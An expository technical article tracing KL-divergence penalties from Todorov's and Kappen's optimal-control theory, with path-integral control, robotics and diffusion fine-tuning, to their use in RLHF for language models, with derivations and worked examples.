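# KL penalties from optimal control to reinforcement learning from human feedback

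## What a KL penalty is and what it does to a choice

A KL penalty reduces the reward for behaviour that departs from a default. The default is a probability distribution, such as the way a drone drifts in the wind with its controls idle, or the way a language model continues a text before it is trained on human ratings. To improve on the default, a designer sets a reward for good outcomes and subtracts a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951, measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

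Researchers in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system at minimum cost, adopted the penalty in the 2000s because it made hard problems solvable. Since 2019, developers of language models have used it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a model trains against a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, writes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered the control results independently. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, remark that few people understood the motivation for the penalty, even though the method was immensely popular. People now give several reasons for the penalty, some about safety, and it is an open question how many of them follow from the control theorists' reasons.

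### Policies, rewards and the Bellman equation

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), so the model is a policy. A reward is a number that scores what happens. Control theorists usually work with costs, which are rewards with the sign flipped.

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a cost or reward at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

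The best action now depends on everything that comes after it, and the number of possible futures grows exponentially with time. The usual remedy is to compress the future into one number per state. The optimal cost-to-go $v(x)$ is the expected total cost of starting in state $x$ and acting as well as possible from there on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, writes as

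$$v(x)=\min_u\left\{\ell(x,u)+\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(\cdot\mid x,u)}[v(x')]\right\}$$

Here $\ell(x,u)$ is the immediate cost of action $u$ in state $x$, and $x'$ is the next state. The equation is hard to solve because the unknown $v$ appears on both sides, with a minimization in between. If the cost of acting is a KL divergence, the minimization has a closed-form solution, and the equation becomes linear after a change of variable. The same solution appears in the simpler case of a single choice with no future costs.

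### The divergence and its direction

For a policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the same outcomes $y$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, with outcomes drawn from $\pi$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The log ratio for a single outcome can be negative, but the average never is, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are the same.

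The order of the two distributions matters. The divergence of a coin that always lands tails from a fair coin is log 2, or 0.69 nats. In the other order it is infinite, because the fair coin can land heads and the tails-only coin never does. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) follows the common usage, in which "reverse" KL puts the policy first and "forward" KL puts the reference first. Todorov's control cost and the usual RLHF penalty both put the policy first. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that this order is also the convenient one, because a developer can estimate the divergence by sampling from the model in training and scoring the samples under both models.

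When the policy is the first argument of the KL divergence, the penalty is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the reference. The policy must therefore give such outcomes zero probability too. Todorov states this as an explicit constraint and considers it a benefit, because it prevents the controller from jumping straight to the goal or making other physically impossible moves.

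The rule has much less force for language models than in Todorov's physical examples, where it was an outright prohibition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, notes that language models usually give every token some probability, though whole sequences can be astronomically unlikely. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, each with reference probability one in ten. A policy that always gives this answer diverges from the reference by about 230 nats. The resulting penalty is large, but a large enough reward will outweigh it, as will a small enough weight on the penalty.

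Putting the reference first in the KL divergence gives the forward divergence, for which GX-Chen and colleagues derive a different family of optimal distributions. The best policy can put probability on an outcome outside the reference's support (the set of outcomes it gives nonzero probability) if that outcome has a higher reward than any inside, because the forward divergence doesn't directly penalize probability there.

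### The penalized choice and its solution

The objective is expected reward minus the priced divergence:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL coefficient $\beta$, a positive number, is the price per nat. Both terms are averages under $\pi$, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

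This would be a KL divergence if the denominator summed to one. Call its sum $Z$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi^*)$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, we only need to minimize the last divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero at $\pi=\pi^*$. The solution is exponential reweighting, which multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Dymetman stresses that the argument uses no calculus, only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. The one condition is that $Z$ be finite, which holds whenever there are finitely many outcomes or the reward has an upper bound.

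The same line shows that using any other policy $\pi$ lowers the penalised objective by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi^*)$, a result that *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) calls standard. This divergence compares $\pi$ with the target $\pi^*$, while the one in the penalty compares it with the reference. In practice, training moves a language model towards $\pi^*$ by sampling responses, rather than computing $\pi^*$ by listing every possible response, and may stop well short of it.

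### Todorov's coin

Todorov illustrates the trade-off with a coin toss. Heads has a cost of 1, tails has a cost of 0, and the reference is a fair coin. The controller may bias the coin by any amount, but it incurs a penalty of 1 per nat of KL divergence from the fair coin.

Exponential reweighting gives heads a weight of $0.5\,e^{-1}$, about 0.18, and tails a weight of 0.5. After rescaling, the probability of heads is 0.27. The divergence from the fair coin is about 0.11 nats, so the total cost is 0.27 + 0.11 = 0.38. Leaving the coin fair has a total cost of 0.50. Forcing tails every time reduces the expected toss cost to zero, but the divergence raises the total to 0.69.

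At the optimum, the cost plus the log ratio is the same for both faces. Heads has a cost of 1 and a log ratio of −0.62, which sum to 0.38. Tails has a cost of 0 and a log ratio of 0.38, which also sum to 0.38. If one face had a lower sum, shifting a little more probability onto it would lower the expected cost plus the KL penalty.

A larger β keeps the coin closer to fair. The probability of heads is 0.475 at β = 10, 0.12 at β = 0.5, and about one in 22,000 at β = 0.1. As β goes to infinity, the best policy approaches the reference. As β goes to zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward outcomes among those the reference gives some probability, and ties keep the odds they had under the reference. When β is exactly zero, the reference no longer limits which outcomes the policy can choose or sets the odds among ties. Korbak and colleagues point out that a language model at the optimum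 of the unpenalized problem produces only the top-scoring sequence, or a few tied ones, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

The effect of β is easiest to see in the odds between two outcomes:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

GX-Chen and colleagues use this formula to predict when the most likely answer under the optimal policy changes. In their example, one answer has reward 0.75 and reference log-probability −4.05, and a rarer one has reward 1.0 and log-probability −5.95. The two are equally likely when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The higher-reward answer is more likely when β is below that value, and the other is more likely when β is above it. If two answers have equal rewards, changing β does not change their relative odds.

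The formula also shows that a policy can collapse onto a few outputs despite the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two answers that are equally likely under the reference and whose rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the better answer becomes $e^{100}$ times as likely as the other, a factor above $10^{43}$. The other answer keeps a nonzero probability, but one too small for it ever to be sampled in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that if the reference gives every action some probability, so does the optimum, but its conclusion that collapse cannot happen is too strong for practice.

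### Penalty, constraint and entropy bonus

A KL constraint sets a budget ε for the divergence, and the problem is to maximize expected reward subject to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\varepsilon$. Writers often describe the penalty as a constraint that keeps the policy near the reference, although it sets no such budget. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses the constrained form for RLHF, with a budget for every prompt. The solution is again exponential reweighting, but a Lagrange multiplier replaces β, with its value set so that the policy uses exactly its budget.

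For any one problem, then, a binding limit on the KL divergence is equivalent to a penalty with some coefficient, but the matching coefficient can change with the problem. Suppose heads on Todorov's coin has a cost of 2 instead of 1. With the coefficient fixed at 1, the probability of heads falls from 0.27 to 0.12 and the divergence triples to 0.33 nats. With the divergence limited to 0.11 nats, the probability of heads stays at 0.27 and the matching coefficient doubles to 2. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves a similar equivalence for a further KL constraint on top of the RLHF objective, and notes that the matching coefficient generally depends on the prompt, the reward and the base model.

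So a value of β means little without the scale of the reward, and fixing β does not cap the divergence in advance. It does guarantee that the optimal policy's penalty is never larger than its gain in expected reward. With a single β across many prompts, the policy can move a long way on some of them and hardly at all on others.

Reinforcement-learning researchers met this difficulty before RLHF. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) limits how far each update can move the policy from its previous version, as measured by KL divergence. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that a limit was used because no single penalty coefficient β works well across different problems, or even throughout one training run. *Trust-PCL* (2017) attributes the problem within a run to the distribution of rewards, which shifts as the policy improves, and searches for the coefficient that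 matches a chosen limit. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) adjusts the coefficient during training, raising it when the measured divergence exceeds the limit and lowering it when the divergence falls below.

An entropy bonus rewards randomness for its own sake. Entropy, $H(\pi)=-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. If the reference is uniform over $k$ outcomes, the divergence equals $\log k-H(\pi)$, so penalizing the divergence and paying for entropy come to the same thing, as Dymetman shows. Todorov's fair coin is such a case. For any other reference the penalty contains one more term:

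$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]$$

The extra term favours outcomes that are likely under the reference. Suppose a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, and keep the cost of heads and the coefficient on the penalty or bonus at 1. The optimal probability of heads is 0.77 with a KL penalty but still 0.27 with an entropy bonus, which doesn't depend on the bend. The difference is very large for a language model, because a uniform distribution over tokens produces gibberish while the pretrained reference produces fluent text. Some developers use both terms with separate coefficients. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the entropy term then flattens the reference before the reward acts on it.

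### From control terms to language-model terms

Todorov lets the controller set the probabilities of the next state directly, whereas an ordinary MDP gives it a list of actions. The lecture slides *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (Todorov, 2014) describe a controller that can impose any dynamics but is penalized for pushing the system away from its passive dynamics, the way it moves with no control applied. This is a strong idealization for a machine with motors and inertia, but it is literally true of a language model. In the token-level process that *Collab* (2025) describes, the chosen token is appended to the text with no chance involved, so a probability for each next token is a probability for each next state.

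One can also treat the whole response as a single action, without using states, as Korbak and colleagues do. This does not change the penalty. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) states that the expected sum of the per-token divergences equals the divergence between whole sequences, provided that both use the same token probabilities and the same rule for ending the text. Exponential reweighting also works token by token, with the best achievable value of what follows in place of the reward.

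| Optimal control | Language-model training |
|---|---|
| State | Prompt plus the tokens generated so far |
| Passive dynamics | Next-token probabilities of the reference model |
| Controlled dynamics | Next-token probabilities of the model in training |
| State cost | Minus the reward, which usually comes once, for the finished response |
| KL control cost, at a price of 1 per nat | KL penalty, at a price of β per nat |
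| Optimal cost-to-go | Minus the best achievable future reward, net of penalties |
| Terminal state | End of the response |

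## Path-integral control: solving noisy control problems by sampling

Todorov's coin involves a single decision, but a drone in gusty wind has to be steered at every instant, and the right push now depends on where the wind may carry it later. Kappen (2004), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, studied this kind of problem both to compute good controls efficiently and to understand how noise changes what good control is. A longer 2005 paper, *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, presents the same theory in detail.

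In continuous time the Bellman equation becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation. Its solution $J(x,t)$ is the optimal cost-to-go from state $x$ at time $t$. The standard numerical method solves the equation on a grid of states. With 100 points per dimension, a system with three state variables needs a million grid points, and one with twelve needs $10^{24}$.

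Without noise, one can solve ordinary differential equations for a single best path and ignore the rest of the state space. This doesn't work with noise, because the system won't stay on a single path. For noisy systems, Kappen knew of no alternative to the HJB equation except in special cases such as linear dynamics with quadratic costs.

### From a nonlinear equation to a linear one

The theory covers systems of the form

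$$dx=(b(x,t)+u)\,dt+d\xi$$

Here $b$ is the drift, meaning the motion with the controls off, $u$ is the control, and $d\xi$ is a random Gaussian kick with mean zero and covariance $\nu\,dt$. The controller minimizes the expected value of

$$\phi(x(t_f))+\int_t^{t_f}\left(V(x,\tau)+\tfrac12u^{\top}Ru\right)d\tau$$

The end cost $\phi$ depends on the final state, $V$ is the cost of the states along the way, and the matrix $R$ weights the cost of control effort. The functions $b$, $V$ and $\phi$ can be arbitrarily complicated, but the control must enter the dynamics linearly and its cost must be quadratic.

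In one dimension, where $\nu$ and $R$ are plain numbers, the HJB equation is

$$-\partial_tJ=\min_u\left\{\tfrac12Ru^2+V+(b+u)\,\partial_xJ+\tfrac12\nu\,\partial_x^2J\right\}$$

The expression in braces is quadratic in $u$, so its minimum is at $u^*=-\partial_xJ/R$. The best control pushes the state toward lower cost-to-go, and pushes less hard when effort is penalized more heavily. Substituting $u^*$ back in leaves a term $-(\partial_xJ)^2/2R$, which makes the equation nonlinear.

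The next step is to write $J=-\lambda\log\psi$ for some constant $\lambda$. The squared term becomes $-\frac{\lambda^2}{2R}(\partial_x\psi/\psi)^2$. The second derivative of $J$ contributes a similar term with the opposite sign, $+\frac{\lambda\nu}{2}(\partial_x\psi/\psi)^2$. The two cancel when $\lambda=\nu R$, and what remains is linear in $\psi$:

$$\partial_t\psi=\frac{V}{\lambda}\psi-b\,\partial_x\psi-\tfrac12\nu\,\partial_x^2\psi,\qquad\psi(x,t_f)=e^{-\phi(x)/\lambda}$$

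The function $\psi$ is a desirability function: it is large where the future cost is small.

The log transform predates Kappen's work. He traces it to Schrödinger, who used it to get from classical mechanics to the wave equation, and credits Fleming with its first use in control theory, in 1978. In 1982 Fleming and Mitter observed that inferring the hidden state of certain noisy systems can be turned into a control problem, as Kappen and Ruiz (2015) recount in *Adaptive importance sampling for control and inference*. Patil (2025), in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control*, traces the first sampling method of this type to Itami's work in the early 2000s on control problems without noise. Kappen's contribution was to show that for a class of noisy problems, the method's only approximation is the sampling itself.

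### The condition on noise and cost

In several dimensions the cancellation requires $R\nu=\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so the cost matrix $R$ must be proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance $\nu$. Control must be penalized lightly in noisy directions and heavily in quiet ones, and no control is allowed in a direction without noise. If the control acts through a matrix $B$, the condition becomes $\nu=\lambda BR^{-1}B^{\top}$. For example, when a motor pushes an object, the force directly changes only the velocity, so the noise must also act directly only on the velocity.

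*A Generalized Path Integral Control Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Theodorou, Buchli and Schaal, 2010) offers two intuitions for the condition. It makes little sense to penalize an unreliable control heavily, and large disturbances call for strong corrections, which should therefore be penalized lightly. These intuitions make the condition more plausible, but they don't explain why the two matrices should be exactly inverse to each other. For example, there is no reason for a motor's energy use to depend on the variance of the wind. The reason for imposing the condition is that it makes the equation linear.

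How restrictive this assumption is depends on the system. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015) calls it not too restrictive, since in many systems the noise acts only where the actuators do. The assumption fails when strong disturbances act on parts of the state that the actuators cannot affect directly. Patil reviews attempts to remove the restriction and concludes that none is satisfactory.

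### An average over uncontrolled trajectories

A result called the Feynman-Kac formula gives the solution of the linear equation as an average over random paths:

$$\psi(x,t)=\mathbb{E}_0\left[\exp\left(-\frac1\lambda\Big(\phi(x(t_f))+\int_t^{t_f}V\,d\tau\Big)\right)\right]$$

The subscript 0 means that the trajectories start at $x$ and run with the controls off. Over a very short time step, the linear equation makes $\psi$ at the current state equal to the average of $\psi$ at the next state, under drift and noise alone, times a discount $e^{-V\,dt/\lambda}$. Repeating the step leads to the final time, where the end cost fixes $\psi$. None of these steps involves a minimization, so we can compute the cost of the best control without knowing that control.

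This suggests a simple algorithm. Simulate many trajectories from the current state without control, and give each the weight $w_i=e^{-C_i/\lambda}$, where $C_i$ is its state and end cost. The average weight estimates $\psi$, and the control comes from the first random kick of each trajectory:

$$\hat u\,dt=\frac{\sum_iw_i\,d\xi_i}{\sum_iw_i}$$

If trajectories that happened to start with a push to the left mostly ended well, the controller steers left. Kappen uses a variant that accounts for the state cost $V$ by removing each trajectory with probability $V\,dt/\lambda$ at each step, instead of discounting it.

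The cost-to-go, $J=-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_0[e^{-C/\lambda}]$, has the form of a free energy in statistical physics, with trajectories replacing the configurations of a material, cost replacing energy, and $\lambda$ replacing temperature. For Todorov's coin at $\lambda=1$, the average of $e^{-1}$ and $e^0$ is 0.684, and minus its logarithm is 0.38, the optimal cost found earlier. For a given set of uncontrolled trajectories, a high $\lambda$ makes low-cost and high-cost ones count almost equally, while a low $\lambda$ lets the lowest-cost ones dominate.

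The analogy lets control theorists borrow approximation methods from physics, and work on this continues. In *The response field approach to path integral control*, Stamatescu (2026) applies a technique for systems far from equilibrium and finds that the average of one of its auxiliary variables gives the gradient of $J$, and so the optimal control. He also shows that a disturbance can affect the controlled system before it happens if the optimal control is recomputed to account for it, because the controller prepares for what it expects. He presents this exploratory work as groundwork for later approximations.

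### The double slit

In Kappen's test problem, a particle moves right at constant speed while noise and control push it up or down. Halfway along, at time 1, it meets a wall with two openings, one between heights −6 and −4 and one between 6 and 8. Hitting the wall has infinite cost. At time 2 the particle incurs an end cost of half its squared height, so it should finish near zero. The noise variance is 1 per unit time and $R=0.1$, which makes $\lambda=0.1$.

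The simple algorithm does badly because so few uncontrolled trajectories get through the wall. If a particle starts at height 0, its height when it reaches the wall has a standard deviation of 1, so the nearer opening is four standard deviations away. About 3 uncontrolled trajectories in 100,000 get through. With 100,000 trajectories, Kappen found errors in $J$ of up to about 6 for some starting heights. Since $\psi=e^{-J/\lambda}$, an error of 6 in $J$ changes $\psi$ by a factor of $e^{60}$.

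Importance sampling addresses this problem by steering simulated trajectories toward success, then correcting their weights for the steering. Each starting height has an optimal noise-free path through each of the two openings. The sampler picks one of these paths at random and adds noise around it. It then multiplies each trajectory's weight by the ratio of its probability without steering to its probability with steering. With only 100 trajectories, the largest error fell to about 0.1.

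This is a good result, but it relied on two guiding paths that can be written down by hand in this example. In a harder problem, finding them takes a separate optimization. Patil cites a proof that in certain cases the number of samples needed grows only logarithmically with the dimension of the control. But 100,000 samples can be too few even for a one-dimensional problem like the double slit if good trajectories are rare enough.

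### When to choose

The second aim was to understand noise. Suppose the two openings are very narrow and lie at heights +1 and −1, and ignore the end cost. With time $T$ left before the wall, the optimal control is

$$u=\frac1T\left(\tanh\frac{x}{\nu T}-x\right)$$

Near the centre, the control is roughly $\frac{x}{T}\left(\frac{1}{\nu T}-1\right)$, which changes sign at $\nu T=1$. It pushes the particle back towards the middle when $\nu T>1$ and towards the closer opening when $\nu T<1$.

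For $\nu=1$ and a particle at height 0.1, the best control with two time units left is −0.025, a slight push back to the centre. With half a unit left, it is +0.19, towards the upper opening. A controller that ignored the noise would already apply +0.45 with two units left. The noise-aware controller waits because random motion will probably carry the particle towards one of the openings anyway, and effort spent on choosing an opening early may be wasted.

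Kappen compares this to a phase transition, in which a small change in temperature produces a different kind of state. His other example is a drunken spider that can walk home over a narrow bridge or around a lake. At a noise level of 0.001, the spider should cross the bridge from most starting points near it, because that route is shorter. At 0.1, it would almost certainly fall in, so it should go around. Planning for the expected motion, with the random kicks averaged out, would miss both effects.

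### The quadratic cost is a KL divergence

Over a short step, the uncontrolled system moves by $b\,dt$ plus noise, and the controlled system by $(b+u)\,dt$ plus the same noise. These are two Gaussian distributions with equal variance $\nu\,dt$ and means $u\,dt$ apart. The KL divergence between them is the squared distance between the means over twice the variance, or $u^2\,dt/2\nu$. Adding up the steps along a trajectory, and using $\lambda=\nu R$, gives

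$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_u\parallel p_0)=\mathbb{E}_u\left[\int_t^{t_f}\tfrac12Ru^2\,d\tau\right]$$

where $p_u$ and $p_0$ are the distributions over whole trajectories with and without control. Kappen and Ruiz derive this identity by the same route, a product of small Gaussian steps. With the numbers of the double slit, a steady push of 2 for one time unit has a control cost of 0.2. Its divergence from the uncontrolled motion is 2 nats, at a price of 0.1 per nat.

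So $\lambda$ is the KL coefficient β. The identity also explains the condition on noise and cost. In several dimensions, the KL divergence per step is $\frac12u^{\top}\nu^{-1}u\,dt$, and the control cost is a fixed multiple of it for every $u$ only if $R=\lambda\nu^{-1}$. The log transform therefore makes a problem linear exactly when the control cost is a KL penalty. Control in a direction without noise would move the system to states it never reaches uncontrolled, so the penalty would be infinite.

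The optimal distribution over trajectories is then exponential reweighting again:

$$p^*(\text{trajectory})=\frac{p_0(\text{trajectory})\,e^{-C/\lambda}}{\psi(x,t)}$$

The desirability $\psi$ is the normalizing constant. Kappen and Ruiz prove that, under the optimal control, the sum of the state cost, the end cost and λ times the log ratio is the same for every trajectory, as it was for both faces of the coin. A single trajectory would therefore be enough to measure $J$ exactly. The optimal control isn't known in advance, but a better controller makes a better sampler, so one can alternate between improving the two.

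The original papers of 2004 and 2005 do not use the KL divergence. They penalize control effort, and they adopt the condition on noise because it makes the problem solvable. The uncontrolled dynamics, such as a drone drifting with the wind, served as the reference because they were physically given and easy to simulate, not because they were good behaviour.

### From simulations to robots

Theodorou and colleagues turned the theory into a learning algorithm, Policy Improvement with Path Integrals (PI²). It tries several versions of a movement, each with noise added to its parameters, and weights each version by its exponentiated negative cost. It then updates the parameters by the weighted average of the noise. The algorithm needs no gradients of the cost and, in its basic form, no model of the robot.

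On simulated arms with 50 joints, PI² reached a final cost of about 2,800, while three gradient-based methods each ended at 19,500 or more. On a simulated robot dog with 12 joints, it lengthened a jump over a gap by about 15 cm after about 30 trials. The physical robot was not available for the experiment.

PI² departs from the theory in ways that change what the penalty means. The designer now adds the noise for exploration, so the reference is the robot's current behaviour with random variations, and it changes with each update. PI² also replaces the temperature with a rescaling of the costs in each batch, which gives the best trial weight 1 and the worst $e^{-10}$, about one in 22,000, whatever the costs were. The penalty per nat is therefore no longer fixed. Theodorou and colleagues also tried costs that violated the theory's requirement of a quadratic control cost, and several times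 the algorithm worked just as well.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) returns to planning with a model. It plans a short way ahead, carries out the first control, and plans again from the new state. *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* compares sampling the uncontrolled dynamics to switching a machine on and waiting for its natural noise to produce interesting behavior. This would take a long time because a well-built machine has very little noise. MPPI therefore samples around the current plan with extra noise and corrects the sample weights for both changes. A graphics processor simulates the trajectories in parallel, and the controller replans every 20 milliseconds.

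The extra noise made a large difference in a simulated task where a cart had to swing a pole upright and balance it. With only the system's natural noise, the cart never succeeded. On a simulated race track, MPPI slid the car through turns at close to the target speed of 7 metres per second, while a standard method based on local approximations braked before turning. MPPI also flew a simulated quadrotor through a forest faster than the standard method. MPPI did better partly because sampling can handle a sudden penalty for crashing, which a smooth approximation cannot represent well.

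The method has since been used on hardware. Patil describes an MPPI controller on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot that updates its plan 100 times a second using 30 to 50 parallel simulations. The robot climbed obstacles nearly as tall as itself and sometimes braced its body against them, which nobody had programmed it to do.

### Fine-tuning image generators

Diffusion and flow models generate images by starting from random noise and changing it in many small steps. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, treat the steps as a control problem. The pretrained model supplies the uncontrolled dynamics, fine-tuning adds a control, and the end cost is minus the score from a reward model:

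$$dX_t=\left(b(X_t,t)+\sigma(t)u(X_t,t)\right)dt+\sigma(t)\,dB_t$$

Here $dB_t$ is standard Gaussian noise, and the control cost is $\frac12\|u\|^2$. Control and noise enter through the same factor $\sigma$, so the condition that restricts robot designers holds automatically, with $\lambda=1$. Given the starting noise, the control cost is the KL divergence of the controlled process from the pretrained one.

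That last proviso causes a problem. The aim is to reweight the finished images by the exponential of their reward, with β = 1, but the control can act only after the starting noise $X_0$ has been drawn. Suppose half of all starting points always lead to an image with reward 0 and the other half to one with reward 1. Exponential reweighting would produce the better image 73% of the time, but no control can change the proportion from 50%. In general, the fine-tuned distribution contains an unwanted factor that depends on the cost-to-go from $X_0$. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that language models don't have this problem because they have no starting noise.

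Their solution, which they call a memoryless schedule, is to use so much noise in the early steps that the finished image is independent of $X_0$. The unwanted factor is then the same for all images and disappears in the rescaling. In a common type of flow model, where the state at time $t$ is $t$ times an image plus $1-t$ times noise, the schedule is $\sigma(t)^2=2(1-t)/t$. This noise level grows without bound as $t$ approaches 0, the start of the process, and falls to zero at the end.

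Reweighting random samples would fail for images, for the same reason as in the double slit. Adjoint matching instead carries the gradient of the reward backwards along each generated trajectory and trains the control to match the result. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) explains that this backward signal omits some terms that take a lot of computation, so it is generally not the true gradient, but the optimal control stays the same. The paper also extends the training objective to other noise schedules, for which the memoryless argument no longer guarantees the reweighted distribution.

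Unlike the wind, the pretrained model has learned what real images look like, so staying near it has some value in itself. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that most earlier methods for fine-tuning image models largely ignored the pretrained distribution and optimized only the reward. Reward models are neural networks with exploitable errors, and images that exploit these errors contain visible artefacts. The KL term here partly guards against a faulty reward, which it did not need to do in Kappen's papers, where the cost function was correct by assumption.

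## Linearly solvable Markov decision processes and KL control

Kappen's theory covers systems that move continuously under Gaussian noise. Many decisions instead involve discrete choices, such as which neighbour an internet router passes a packet to, or whether a factory owner repairs a machine this week or waits. In 2006, Todorov asked whether linear control problems exist for arbitrary dynamics. His paper *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* describes a class of MDPs for discrete problems in which the Bellman equation also becomes linear. Kappen and Todorov worked independently, but *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) traces both results to the same earlier work on the log transform.

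### Choosing probabilities instead of actions

In an ordinary MDP, the only general way to find the best action is to try them all. Todorov observes that labels such as "go left" and "go right" stand for transition probabilities, which vary continuously. If the controller chooses these probabilities directly, a formula can give the best choice without a search.

A controller with this much power would simply jump to the cheapest state, as *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) points out. The problem becomes interesting only when control has a cost:

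$$\ell(x,u)=q(x)+\mathrm{KL}\left(u(\cdot\mid x)\parallel p(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

Here $p(x'\mid x)$ is the passive dynamics, $u(x'\mid x)$ is the distribution the controller chooses, and $q(x)$ is the cost of being in state $x$. The designer can choose any function for $q$, but the control cost must have this form.

On a graph, the passive dynamics are usually a random walk, which moves to each neighbour with equal probability. In problems such as internet routing, the modeller invents this reference, since packets do not actually move at random. A drone's drift in the wind, by contrast, is a physical process that exists independently of the model. Todorov remarks that the notion of passive dynamics was previously rare in discrete problems.

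Todorov's 2006 paper also gives the control cost an economic interpretation, in which the system prefers to follow its passive dynamics but accepts payment to do otherwise. Before each step, the controller sets a price of $\log(u/p)$ for each possible next state. It then pays the price of whichever state occurs, or collects money if that price is negative. The average payment is the KL divergence. With the biased coin from earlier, the controller pays 0.38 for tails and collects 0.62 for heads.

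### The linear Bellman equation

With this cost, the Bellman equation is

$$v(x)=q(x)+\min_u\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim u(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{u(x'\mid x)}{p(x'\mid x)}+v(x')\right]$$

Define the desirability $z(x)=e^{-v(x)}$, so that $v(x')=-\log z(x')$. The expression in brackets becomes $\log\frac{u}{p\,z}$, which has the same form as in the single choice, so exponential reweighting again gives the minimum:

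$$u^*(x'\mid x)=\frac{p(x'\mid x)\,z(x')}{\sum_{y}p(y\mid x)\,z(y)}$$

and what remains is $v(x)=q(x)-\log\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x)z(x')$. Exponentiating minus both sides gives

$$z(x)=e^{-q(x)}\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x)\,z(x'),\qquad\text{or}\qquad z=e^{-q}\cdot Pz$$

where $P$ is the matrix of passive transition probabilities and the multiplication by $e^{-q}$ acts on each state separately. The equation contains no minimization and no products of unknowns.

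A small case shows how it works. Take a corridor with a goal at one end and two other squares, one near the goal and one far from it. Each step that begins off the goal costs 1. Without control, a walker on the near square moves to the goal or the far square with equal probability, and a walker on the far square moves to the near square or stays put with equal probability. The goal has $z=1$, and the other squares satisfy

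$$z_{\text{near}}=e^{-1}\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12z_{\text{far}}\right),\qquad z_{\text{far}}=e^{-1}\left(\tfrac12z_{\text{near}}+\tfrac12z_{\text{far}}\right)$$

The solution is 0.192 for the near square and 0.043 for the far one, so the costs-to-go are 1.65 and 3.14. The optimal controller steps from the near square to the goal with probability 0.96, and from the far square to the near one with probability 0.82.

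Apart from a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, the formula for $u^*$ weights each next state by the same desirability, whatever the current state. Todorov calls this a high-level controller because it sends the system towards good states without specifying the route.

The KL penalty also favours states from which several routes lead to the goal. In one of Todorov's example graphs, either path will do at one state, so the random walk is already optimal and the control cost is zero. At another state only one direction is good, and steering that way adds 0.6 to the cost. The penalty thus rewards tolerance for error, which an ordinary shortest-path calculation ignores.

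### Solving the equation

The simplest method, power iteration, starts with every $z$ at 1 and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. In the corridor, five rounds bring $z$ at the near square to 0.193, within 1% of the answer. Todorov proves that the iteration always converges. It converges faster when state costs are high or when the passive dynamics soon reach a terminal state. In simulations on randomly generated problems, the number of rounds needed did not grow systematically with the number of states.

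Since the terminal values are known, a standard linear solver also works. Policy iteration, a common method for ordinary MDPs, alternates between computing the cost of the current policy, which requires solving a linear system, and improving the policy. The new formulation requires solving only one linear system in total, which Todorov describes as half a step of policy iteration.

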